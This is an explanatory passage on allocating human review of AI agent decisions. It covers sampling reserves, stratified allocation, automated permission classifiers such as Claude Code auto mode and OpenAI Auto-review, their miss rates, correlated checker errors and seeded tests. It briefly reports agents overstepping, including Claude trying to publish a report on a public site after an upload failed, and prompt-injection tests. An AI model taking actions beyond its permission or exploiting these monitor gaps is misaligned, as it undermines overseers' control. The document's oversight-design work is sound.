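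Only labeling the gift-card refund could change a default. The models' average estimate of the chance of harm is 5.5%, just below the 5.7% at which refusing becomes better, so the company allows these refunds. A "harmful" label would make the second model ten times as credible as the first and raise the estimate to 9.2%. The company would then refuse the refunds, saving $18.66 on each. The chance of that label is 5.5%, so labeling this refund is worth about $1.03 per future refund.

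The zeros in that column show a weakness of the rule. It calculates the value of a review from the models' own estimates, so it assigns no value to checking something they agree on, even when they share a mistake. Two models trained on the same clean first day would both underrate the billing changes.

Agents also repeat themselves, so a rule that ranks each decision separately can waste reviews on duplicates. The 30 most uncertain decisions could be 30 copies of one request from an agent stuck in a loop, and reviewers would learn little after labeling the first. To avoid this, the company can rescore the list after each label, or group similar decisions and review one from each group. Variety seems to help. In *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025), a model trained on randomly chosen cases ended at 61.9% accuracy, one trained on its least confident cases at 63.4%, and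 one trained on cases chosen by BADGE, a rule that combines uncertainty with variety, at 64.6%. The BADGE model had passed the random model's final score by the time it had used three-quarters of the labels.

A poor early model will choose the wrong decisions for people to review. *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages* (2025) describes this "cold start", where a new classifier begins with random weights and its uncertainty estimates are not yet informative. One remedy is to choose the first batch at random, but this takes many reviews when harm is rare. At a prevalence of 0.77%, finding 20 harmful decisions takes about 2,600 random reviews, which would use the example company's entire review budget for nine days, even if reviewers made no mistakes. The company would do better to start with past incidents and rejections as well as a random sample.

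Recent evidence from language models is mixed. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on preferences between answers. Choosing the answers by uncertainty was little or no better than choosing them at random, and each round took about 20 times as long, though it did prevent some collapses in the general ability of one of the weaker models. They tested only one active rule and suggest that models with so much prior knowledge can learn from almost any sample. *SynAct* (2026), which trains agents on expert feedback, found that a rule using information about outcomes beat random and entropy-based selection in eight settings, though on only two benchmarks. A company should therefore compare any selection rule with random selection before adopting it.

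### A separate queue for informative cases

One way out of the billing-settings trap is to score each kind of case optimistically, using the highest value its data leave plausible. After twenty clean reviews, a harm rate of about 14% is still plausible even if reviewers catch everything, so an optimistic score would keep billing changes under review. Jiang and colleagues' own method does this by selecting a case if its estimate plus an allowance for uncertainty exceeds the cut-off. The allowance shrinks as labels accumulate. Under their guarantees, halving the average loss takes about four times as many rounds, or about eight times as many for a learner that collects labels only at the start.

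Lykouris and Weng show that optimism can still fail when reviewers are scarce. In their example, half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but videos stay relevant for a much shorter time. Even the most optimistic value of reviewing a video is lower than the value of reviewing a text, so reviewers spend all their time on texts. Because the software has no data on videos, it estimates their average harm at zero and leaves them all up. In a simulation of 100,000 periods, the optimistic rule never sent a video to a reviewer.

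Optimism fails here because it inflates only the value of reviewing the current post. A video's label is mainly useful for decisions about later posts, because a few labels would show that the software should remove videos by default.

Lykouris and Weng therefore add the separate queue mentioned at the start, which holds one post at a time and has priority. For each type of post, the algorithm keeps a range of plausible values for average harm:

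average harm so far ± constant × √(ln t / n)

Here t is the number of periods so far and n is the number of posts of that type already reviewed. A new post qualifies for the separate queue only if this range extends clearly above and below zero, which means the right default is in doubt.

With these additions, the algorithm learned early in the simulation that videos were harmful. The queue also adapts to the pace of the work, unlike a fixed team set aside for labelling. At the example company, the unusual email wouldn't qualify, but the gift-card refund would, because the break-even rate is between 1% and 10%.

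The guarantee assumes that verdicts are always correct and that harm rates never change. The second assumption is a poor one for agents, because their behaviour can change whenever the company installs a new model. After such a change, the company should widen its ranges again so that it reconsiders questions it had settled.

### Estimating how often agents err

Informative cases make a bad sample for estimating an error rate, because the rule chose them for being unusual. *Generative Active Testing* (2026) notes that when evaluating language models, random samples are unbiased but vary a lot from one draw to the next, while picking from clusters of similar cases may be more representative but can bias the result.

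Decisions can have different chances of being sampled, as long as the company knows each chance and none is zero. It can then estimate total losses by dividing each loss it finds by that decision's chance of selection and adding the results. If reviewers check 16 of the day's 800 refunds at random, each refund has a 2% chance of selection, so each one checked represents 50 refunds. If they check 3 of 7,000 edits, each one checked represents 2,333, so one harmful edit adds about $47,000 to that day's estimate. A single day's estimate is therefore useless, but the errors even out over many days.

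How should the company divide these reviews between classes? For each class, let A be the variance of a single label, n the number of labels, c the cost of one and w the importance of getting that class right. The variance of an average of n labels is A / n, so the company wants to minimise:

w₁A₁/n₁ + w₂A₂/n₂ + …

One more label reduces a class's term by about wA/n² and costs c. If this reduction per unit of cost were larger in one class than in another, moving some of the budget there would help. At the best division, wA/(cn²) is therefore the same in every class, which gives:

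n is proportional to √(w × A / c)

The statistician Jerzy Neyman published the classic version in 1934. The number of labels a class gets scales with the square root of its variance, so a class with four times the variance gets only twice the labels.

Suppose the example company wants to estimate the total daily harm in the three classes its best plan leaves unreviewed. An error in a class's harm rate shifts that total in proportion to the class's number of decisions times its loss, and w is the square of that product. The variance of a yes-or-no label is p × (1 − p), and every review takes three minutes.

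| Class | Decisions × loss | Standard deviation of a label | Square-root share of 30 reviews | Plain random sample of 30 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Workspace edits | $140,000 | 0.07 | 2.8 | 21.4 |
| Customer emails | $400,000 | 0.10 | 11.3 | 6.1 |
| Refunds | $400,000 | 0.14 | 15.9 | 2.4 |

The true total is $12,700 a day. After 20 days, or 600 reviews, and assuming every verdict is correct, the square-root division estimates this total with a standard error of about $4,300, compared with $8,800 for the plain random sample. The random sample would need about four times as many reviews to be as precise. Splitting the reviews equally between the three classes gives a standard error of $4,900, so most of the benefit comes from no longer using 70% of the reviews on edits.

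### Learning the variances along the way

A company won't know the variances in advance. In *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026) estimate them while spending the budget. In their setting, an AI system cheaply predicts the answers to many survey questions, and a smaller number of human answers corrects its average on each question. The allocation depends on the variance that remains for each question after making the best use of the AI's predictions.

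Their method starts with three human answers per question. It then adds an allowance to A, which is larger for questions with few answers, and assigns each further answer to the question with the highest wA/(cn²). Without the allowance, a question that looked easy by chance might not get another answer for a long time.

They compared this with equal allocation, which used the same AI predictions to correct the averages. In simulations with 100 questions, their method reached the same error with up to 22.7% fewer human answers. On a real survey with 68 questions and more than 2,000 respondents, the reduction was at most 4.5%.

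The real survey left less room to improve on equal allocation. In the simulation, equal allocation of 2,000 answers had an expected error 36% higher than an ideal allocation based on known variances. In the survey, the error was only about 10% higher, because the questions were more alike. When Ye and colleagues made the real questions differ in importance, cost and difficulty all at once, their method's error was up to 40% lower than that of equal allocation.

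The method also made mistakes early on. Twenty-five of the survey questions had only two possible answers, and if the first few people happened to agree on one of these, the variance looked small and the method moved on to other questions while its estimate was still wrong. Below about 1,650 total answers, or 24 per question, equal allocation was more accurate.

This second problem would be much worse with agent decisions. If 2% of refunds are harmful, 24 perfect reviews will find no harm 62% of the time, and the measured variance will be zero. But the example company knows roughly what its losses are before it starts, and they range from $20 to $200,000. It should probably set the shares from those losses and cautious guesses at the harm rates, give every class a minimum share, and adjust slowly.

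### The random reserve

A random reserve is the part of the review budget set aside for decisions drawn at random with known probabilities. The draw has to cover all decisions, including those that software would clear or block without a person. Otherwise the company can't learn that it has been refusing good requests, because it never sees what a blocked action would have done.

Suppose the example company reserves 10% of its budget, or 90 minutes a day, to review decisions drawn at random, with equal probability, from all 10,000. An average decision takes just over three minutes to review, so the reserve allows about 29 reviews. These reviews prevent less than $100 of harm a day. As with the class quotas considered earlier, the same 90 minutes would prevent about $3,150 of harm if used to review production changes.

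After about 21 working days, the company has roughly 600 random reviews. If perfect reviewers had found nothing harmful in them, the company could be 95% confident that the true rate of harm was below 3/600, or 0.5%. Reviewers who catch 70% of harmful decisions find harm at only 0.7 times the true rate, so the limit rises to 0.5% / 0.7, or about 0.7%. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the limit would be 3.7%, nearly five times the company's actual rate. The accuracy of the limit therefore depends on how accurately the company has measured its reviewers' catch rate.

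The company should expect reviewers to reject some decisions. If the true rate of harm is 0.77%, 600 decisions contain 4.6 harmful ones on average, and reviewers catch about three. With a 3% false-rejection rate, they also reject about 18 sound decisions, so someone has to check each rejection more thoroughly before counting it as harm.

The company can also infer little about financial losses from a limit on the rate, because those 600 decisions include only about one permission grant, and grants carry more than a third of the expected harm. The company already reviews every grant for other reasons, so it can leave grants out of the draw and divide the reserve among the other classes by the square-root rule.

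### Tax audits and legal documents

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long kept a reserve of this kind. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), who include IRS staff, describe the system in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*. Each year the agency audits about 15,000 returns chosen at random within groups such as income bands (stratified random sampling). It uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to train a risk model. It separately audits returns that look suspicious, but doesn't use those results for either purpose.

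Henderson and colleagues tested whether one process could serve both aims. They replayed random audits from 2006 to 2014. Each method picked 600 returns a year from more than 10,000 and received the results a year late. The bias in the table is the average error in the estimate of underreported tax per return, and the spread is the standard deviation of that error across 20 runs.

| Method | Tax found | Bias | Spread |
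|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All audits at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predicted amounts only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| 10% at random, estimate from the model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| 10% at random, estimate from those audits alone | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% |
| Risk-proportional sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |

Making 10% of the audits random cut the bias by more than half and reduced the tax found by about 5%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. But 60 random audits a year were too few to give a steady estimate on their own. Risk-proportional sampling groups returns by predicted risk, samples the riskier groups more heavily, and picks at random within each group. Every return then has a known chance of selection, so all the sampled audits can contribute to an unbiased estimate. A second version with a spread of 24.5% found $40.5 million.

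The results are encouraging for the example company's 10%, but learning was easier in the test because every method started with two years of random audits and underreporting is far more common than harmful agent decisions. Even random audits led to an adjustment of at least $200 in 47% of cases. Random audits also burden honest people, and random checks similarly burden users when agents have to wait for them. Reviewing decisions afterwards, where possible, avoids most of that burden.

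Lawyers use active learning to search large collections for documents relevant to a case. In continuous active learning, a model ranks the documents, reviewers read those at the top, and the model learns from their verdicts and ranks the rest again. The cycle stops when the top of the list yields few relevant documents. Gordon Cormack and Maura Grossman compared this method with others in 2014, using simulated reviewers on eight review tasks, four of them from real legal matters. Continuous active learning generally required less reading than uncertainty sampling to find the same share of relevant documents, and both did better than training on randomly chosen documents.

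The method works well because every review that trains the model is also likely to find a document the lawyers need. Reviews of high-risk agent decisions serve the same two purposes. But the lawyers' collection stays the same while they work, so they can still find a document they missed earlier. Even so, they commonly read a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate how many relevant ones remain.

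### How large the reserve should be

A fixed share such as 10% is easy to explain and to defend on a busy day, but unlike a target for precision, it has no connection to what the company needs to know. Henderson and colleagues quote 2018 US government guidance that asked agencies to estimate improper payment rates to within three percentage points at 95% confidence. For refunds with a 2% harm rate, meeting that target takes about 84 reviews, or just over five days at 16 a day. The upper limit would then be 5%, which is low enough to confirm that allowing refunds is the right default. For permission grants the same target would be useless, because with a $200,000 loss at stake, an error of three percentage points in the harm rate is $6,000 per grant.

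The company could instead keep adding learning reviews until the next one is worth less than the reviewer time it takes. At $35 a minute, a three-minute review has to be worth at least $105, and reviewing the gift-card refund is easily worth that. This is the right test in principle, but it relies on the models' estimates of their own uncertainty, so it can't replace random checks on cases where that estimate is low.

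The reserve can also shrink over time. Jiang and colleagues describe an early method called "apple tasting", in which the chance of a random check falls as the model learns. This suits stable conditions, but the company should raise the chance again when its agents get a new model, tool or kind of task.

The example company could reasonably start with a 10% reserve, spend most of it on refunds and emails, and cut it to 5% once their harm rates look steady. At current prices, the cut would halve the harm the company fails to avoid because of the reserve, to about $1,575 a day. No study seems to have tested reserve sizes on agent decisions, so both percentages are judgements. If a reserve review turns up something like the billing changes, the company should immediately review more decisions of that kind instead of waiting for the random draw to find another.

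## Using automated checks ahead of human reviewers

Even with a random reserve, people at the example company see little more than 1% of what its agents do, but an automated check can cover all of it. Companies usually layer these checks. Fixed rules settle the cases that need no judgement, a model judges each remaining action, and a person handles what is left. A person's time is by far the most expensive, so the earlier layers should settle nearly everything.

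### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts. It became the starting mode for individual and team plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that version 2.1.283 extended this to every plan. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out the order of the checks, in which the first step that applies settles the matter:

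1. Rules written by the user or the company allow the action, refuse it or require a person's approval.
2. Claude Code allows actions that only read, and edits to files in the working directory, apart from some protected files.
3. A separate model, the classifier, judges everything else, such as shell commands and requests to outside services.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent gets the refusal and looks for another way to do the task.

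Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage classifier. The first stage is a fast filter that gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. The model reasons at length and makes the final decision only if the filter blocks the action. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. However, the second stage also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases where Claude had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could be from about 9% to 30%.

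The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The agent's explanations therefore can't affect the classifier's decision, and hostile text on a web page can't reach the classifier directly. The drawback is that the classifier lacks context. If an agent cancels a job by number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

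By default, auto mode blocks running code downloaded from outside, deleting cloud storage in bulk, overwriting a project's shared history, deploying to production and granting permissions. A user can clear most of these blocks by asking for that exact action, though a vague request such as "clean up the repo" doesn't count. But the classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic lets companies add their own blocks of either kind, those a user can clear and those a user can't, as well as rules that always bring in a person.

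After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, and auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. If false alarms were independent and affected 0.4% of actions, three in a row would almost never happen. Three blocks in a row more likely mean that the agent keeps trying the same thing, or that the classifier lacks some fact about the company's systems, which Anthropic considers the usual reason. In sessions with nobody to ask, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on, so a company that runs agents overnight should read the log of refusals in the morning.

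### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies more on its first layer, a sandbox where it can edit permitted folders and run local commands but can't use the network. It needs approval only to go beyond those limits, and Auto-review sends its requests for approval to a separate agent instead of a person.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative set of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer route after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720.

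According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewing agent also receives tool output and the main agent's visible messages, and can look up missing facts. Anthropic's classifier did worse on the overstepping cases when given this kind of material. OpenAI's design gives the reviewer more context, but misleading text can reach it in more ways. The system interrupts the main agent after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

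Auto-review refused 90.3% of overstepping actions in OpenAI's synthetic tests. This figure can't be compared with Anthropic's 83% because the companies tested different cases. Neither figure covers actions inside the sandbox, which Auto-review never judges, so a company using this design has to keep the sandbox free of anything it can't risk losing.

### What is left for people

If a company also had people review everything the automated check allowed, the catch rate would rise only from 89.0% to 89.6%, judging by Anthropic's 1,053 testers. The testers stopped six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed, and to catch those six, people would have had to review all the harmless commands too.

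Letting people overrule the check could be much worse. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the check stopped. If their approval had been enough to release a command, the check and the testers together would have stopped only 137, or 13%. The testers saw no warning, and people would probably look harder at a command that a check had just blocked. Still, releasing a blocked action should take more than one click.

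A check also changes what reviewers see. Write p for the prevalence before the check. Then:

prevalence among blocked decisions = catch rate × p / [catch rate × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p)]

We assume that the example company's check catches 83% of harmful decisions and blocks 0.4% of sound ones in every class. Anthropic measured those rates on coding work, so the check may perform worse on refunds and emails.

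| Decisions | Number a day | Harmful | Prevalence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All, before the check | 10,000 | 77 | 0.77% |
| Blocked by the check | 103 | 64 | 62% |
| Allowed by the check | 9,897 | 13 | 0.13% |

Reviewing the blocked decisions would take about 330 minutes a day. Most of them are harmful, so reviewers have little reason to start approving everything, and their main job is to unblock the 40 or so sound ones. Among the allowed decisions, only one in 760 is harmful. Someone who checked 100 a day would see a harmful one about every eight working days, and people are less likely to object when harm is that rare.

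*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gives a small example of the same effect. A model screened 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's task. It escalated ten actions, including all seven that overreached. The share of overreaching actions was 39% before screening, 70% among those escalated and zero among those allowed. Screening is unlikely to separate actions this cleanly in ordinary work.

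The check helps most with the decisions that people never review. Under the company's best plan, those decisions carry $36,700 of expected harm a day, and a check that caught 83% would prevent about $30,500 of it.

The automated check leaves less harm for reviewers to find in the grants and production changes they review, so the shadow price of their time falls from $35 a minute to about $6, still ten times the wage. If reviewers caught 70% of the harm that the check missed in their 120 decisions, they would avoid another $8,300 a day, but if they caught only 5%, as the testers did, they would avoid about $600, barely more than their $525 in wages. Whether it is worth keeping reviewers after the check therefore depends on the share of the missed harm they catch, which is a different measure from their ordinary catch rate.

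Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves rather than rely on auto mode alone. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who already does this, leaving auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checking each action by hand.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm, meaning harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database, occurred without the user's explicit request in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Manual sessions also had the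 higher rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

Differences in flagging alone could produce this gap, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, six of them seriously harmful. If the safety systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, serious harm would appear in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions, even though the modes were equally safe. Auto mode sessions might well get flagged more often for minor reasons, such as a record of an attempt that the check stopped. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions were in each group or what share of all sessions it flagged.

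Users also chose their own mode. If others behave like the Gusto engineer, manual sessions include more work on live systems, where serious harm is possible. Session length probably biases the comparison the other way. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions under auto mode, and longer sessions give more chances for something to go wrong. A fair test would assign the mode at random and count harm in every session, whether or not the session was flagged.

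Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May contained a refusal by auto mode. This may be evidence that the check is useful, as Vorwerck says, but false alarms could produce the same figure. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 26 checked actions has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

### Tests by outsiders

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to find ones that auto mode missed. Anthropic used some of these attacks to strengthen the check, and Apollo retested it on others that Anthropic had not seen. On those unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of the ones the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of the ones it had caught. Across shared and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% is slightly low because it includes attacks that Anthropic had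 worked on, but the improvement on unseen attacks suggests that the changes do more than fix known cases.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without any check, so the test mainly shows that the models themselves resisted these attacks. The test was more informative about Codex, where Auto-review cut the success rate from 19% to just under 6%. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

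Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) reported a much less favourable result in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for software operations work in which the user's aim was clear, but the exact target, the extent of the change or its risk was not. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of those it should have stopped (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

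Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the workload. Anthropic's cases came from its staff's real sessions, while every request in the stress test was deliberately ambiguous. Anthropic's account of its misses supports this explanation. In most of those it examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it, which is hard to judge for every request in the stress test.

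Coverage explains some of the rest, since 37% of the 253 actions were of kinds that auto mode allows without running the classifier. But the miss rate was still 70.3% for the 160 actions that the classifier checked. It blocked 29.7% of the harmful actions and 31.9% of the acceptable ones, which is no better than chance. Anthropic has added many blocking rules since April, so the current version may do better. Even so, a company whose staff give agents vague instructions shouldn't plan on a 17% miss rate.

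Some mistakes come from judging a command by its text alone. The same cleanup command might delete only old build files in one project but source code in another, depending on each project's scripts. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, a system that runs each command in an isolated environment, gives a model a short report of what changed, and restores the earlier state if the model rejects the changes. On SABER, the safety benchmark for coding agents, harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper and in at least 14.8% with each of six existing systems, including a version of auto mode. That version used an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the result doesn't directly measure Anthropic's product. Caper works only for actions whose effects it can undo, so the example company could use it for workspace edits but not for emails.

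### When two checks make the same mistakes

A company could also put a second model behind the first. If each missed 10% of harmful decisions and their errors were unrelated, both would miss only 1%. In general, if m is the miss rate of each check and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

share missed by both = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this correlation for models judging which of two answers was better. Three leading models from different companies were each 91–93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The table applies that correlation to two checks that each catch 90% of 1,000 harmful decisions. The figures in brackets assume independent errors.

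| | Check B stops it | Check B allows it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Check A stops it | 860 (810) | 40 (90) | 900 |
| Check A allows it | 40 (90) | 60 (10) | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Check B would catch 90 of the 100 decisions that check A missed if the two checks' errors were independent, but it catches only 40 when their errors are correlated. Check B's overall catch rate is 90% in both cases, so the company can't tell them apart by testing check B on its own.

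Using checks from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer, but Hossain and colleagues found almost no such effect among leading models, with correlations of 0.42 across companies and 0.40 within one. Pairing a leading model with a small open one lowered the correlation to 0.07. However, the small models were much less accurate, and a vote among all 11 models was right less often than a vote among the three best. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of automated judge made mistakes in the same places, so using one after the other gained little.

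People are trained differently from models, so we would expect them to make different mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that this has to be measured for each person and machine, and that a badly organised review can destroy the reviewer's independence from the check. For example, a reviewer who knows that the check has passed an action may defer to it.

The testers' errors were only weakly correlated with the check's, at about 0.09. The testers added little mainly because their overall catch rate was low. If their errors had been independent of the check's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands it missed instead of six, and the combined catch rate would still have been only 90.5%.

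### Thresholds with a guarantee

A model that judges actions can also report its confidence, and the company can escalate the cases where confidence is low. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, show how to set the threshold so that, where the model decides alone, it agrees with people at least as often as the company requires:

1. Collect a random set of cases with human verdicts. They mostly used 500.
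2. Have the model judge each case and record its confidence.
3. Start from a very high threshold and count the cases above it where the model and the people disagree.
4. Find the highest true disagreement rate that could plausibly produce so few disagreements.
5. Lower the threshold step by step, and stop before that rate exceeds the permitted limit.

In step 4, "plausibly" means with probability at least δ, the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The rate in that step is the largest one that would produce that many disagreements or fewer with at least this probability. Suppose the company wants 95% agreement and accepts a 10% chance of failure. If there are no disagreements, it needs 45 cases above the threshold, because 0.95⁴⁵ is just under 10%. If there is one disagreement, it needs 77. For 99% agreement, it needs 230 cases with no disagreements.

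Jung and colleagues tested this method on choosing the better of two summaries, with a target of 90% agreement and δ at 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the method met the target 90.8% of the time, and the models decided 56% of cases without a person. Choosing the threshold from the observed disagreement rate, without the margin in step 4, met the target only 47.5% of the time with GPT-4 as the judge. They estimated confidence by having the model imitate several annotators and measuring how far the imitated annotators agreed. This was much better calibrated than asking the model how sure it was.

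The guarantee does not limit the number of escalations. If 44% of the example company's decisions were escalated, people would have to review 4,400 a day. Agreement with human verdicts, like accuracy, is the wrong target when harm is this rare. The verdicts also have to come from careful review, because if they came from people like Anthropic's testers, the method would guarantee agreement with their mistakes.

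*CORA* (2026), a method for agents that operate phone apps, limits harm instead. It picks the most permissive threshold for which:

(harmful cases allowed + 1) / (all labelled cases + 1) ≤ limit

The result keeps the expected share of actions that are both harmful and unreviewed within the limit. For a limit of 0.1%, the company needs at least 999 labelled cases, even if the check lets none of the harmful ones through. Collecting them would take about seven weeks at 29 random reviews a day.

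Such guarantees assume that future cases resemble the labelled ones, so the company would have to start again after changing its agents. *CASEL* (2026) adds that actions within an agent run depend on each other, so only one case per run should count. It also warns that the limit applies to the average across all allowed actions. At the example company, 0.1% is ten decisions a day. Under that limit, five harmful production changes, which cost $50,000, would count as better than ten harmful edits, which cost $200. The company should set a separate limit for each class and keep sending every permission grant to a person, because 20 a day are too few to calibrate a limit quickly.

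### Reviewing plans instead of actions

Since Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests, a company might have people review plans and leave individual actions to automated checks. With about 40 actions in a typical session, the example company's 10,000 decisions would come from about 250 plans. Reviewing every plan for five minutes would take 1,250 minutes a day, which is still over the budget but a small fraction of the time needed to review every action.

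The gap doesn't show that people review plans more carefully, though. If someone objected to 3% of steps and rejected any plan with a step they disliked, they would reject 39% of plans with 16 steps, without paying any more attention to each step. Rejecting a plan also wastes no work, because none has been done yet, and it is a normal way to ask for changes. People who ask for a plan may already be more inclined to check it. Many of the rejected plans were probably safe but not what the user wanted. Measuring a catch rate for plans would require planting dangerous steps in them and counting how many people notice, which nobody seems to have done.

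Plan review also can't catch problems that aren't in the plan. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and when the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt to publish. A person who had approved "upload the report" beforehand could not have foreseen that attempt, just as a reviewer can't foresee hostile instructions that an agent reads halfway through its work.

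*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) deals with this by adding reviews after the plan. Before the agent starts, it must ask about any important choice the plan leaves open. Before it reports back, it must do another review if a tool failed, it materially changed course, or it made ten tool calls or worked for five minutes. The agent does these reviews itself, so they don't replace an independent check, and a review at the end is too late to prevent an irreversible action.

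Some harm appears only when several permitted steps combine. For these cases, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links a request to the earlier steps it builds on and shows their combined consequence. The example company could have people review the plan for any job that includes a production change, run the automated check on each action, and have a person review again if the agent departs from the plan. Permission grants should keep their own review, because the harm depends on who gets access to what, and a plan may list only "set up access".

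## Testing whether the allocation works

The figures that are easiest to collect mostly measure how busy reviewers are. If the example company's three reviewers approved everything without reading it, they would close each case in seconds and the queue would always be empty. If they worked only on refunds, they would close 300 cases a day instead of 120 but stop $2,100 of harm instead of $49,000. The approval rate is no better a guide, because it hardly changes with the catch rate when harm is rare.

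Reviewers' confidence can mislead too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes faulty in ways that didn't show. People who missed the hidden faults were often very confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others produced evidence of the fault but misread it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) tested a new interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully change, so a company that judged the interface by review times and a staff survey would have considered it a success.

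### The share of harm stopped

What the company needs to know is how much of all the harm it stops, including harm in decisions that nobody reviews:

share of harm stopped = share of harm that reaches a reviewer × share of that harm the reviewer stops

Leaving automated checks aside, the example company's figures are:

| Arrangement | Harm reaching a reviewer | Share stopped there | Share of all harm stopped |
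|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Arrival order, 70% catch rate | 3% | 70% | 2% |
| Best plan, 70% catch rate | 66% | 70% | 46% |
| Best plan, 13.6% catch rate | 66% | 13.6% | 9% |

Splitting the figure in two shows where to look for the problem. A company that reviews decisions in arrival order would gain almost nothing from training its reviewers. If reviewers miss most of the errors in the decisions they review, better risk scores would help little.

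Both shares have to be measured in money. In the earlier case, reviewers catch 70% of harmful production changes but only 13.6% of harmful permission grants. They stop about 66% of the harmful decisions they see, because nearly all of those are production changes, but they prevent only 38% of the harm.

Catching a bad action is also useful only to the extent that it prevents loss. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, proposes timing three steps: from the agent's action to an automated flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a fix. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run, a delay that timing only the first two steps would have missed.

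### Building a seeded test

A seeded test places a known harmful case among real ones. Seeds placed in the reviewers' queue measure only what reviewers catch. Pistillo and colleagues propose scattering seeds across everything the agents do and counting how many get past both the automated monitors and the reviewers. They note that nobody has published such a test of the people who handle monitors' flags. Anthropic's testers were coding at the time rather than handling flags.

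The example company should spread its seeds in proportion to expected harm, because if it scattered them evenly over its 10,000 daily decisions, most would be workspace edits. Of 100 seeds, about 51 would be production changes, 37 permission grants, 7 refunds, 4 emails and 1 a workspace edit. The share of seeds that reviewers stop then estimates the share of all harm they stop. Under the best plan, they should stop about 46 of the 100 seeds. The company would have to add the seeds over several weeks, since agents request only 20 real permission grants a day.

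To build the seeds, the company could:

1. Start from past incidents and near misses, and change the names, amounts and other details. If it used only cases that reviewers had rejected, it would be testing them on harm they already know how to catch.
2. Send each seed through the normal route, with the records a careful reviewer would look up. A seeded refund for a customer who isn't in the database is too easy.
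3. Have a second expert confirm that the case is harmful and that the available evidence shows it.
4. Add sound cases as well, to measure the false-rejection rate.
5. Ask a few colleagues to pick the seeds out of a mixed batch by their appearance, and rebuild any that they can spot.

Approving a seed must have no real effect, a precaution Anthropic also took in its test. The company should also reveal each seed as soon as the reviewer has decided, before anyone warns a customer or starts an investigation. If the seed replaced a real request, that request still needs its own review. The company has to keep seeds out of the data used to train its risk scores, because they would make harm look more common than it is.

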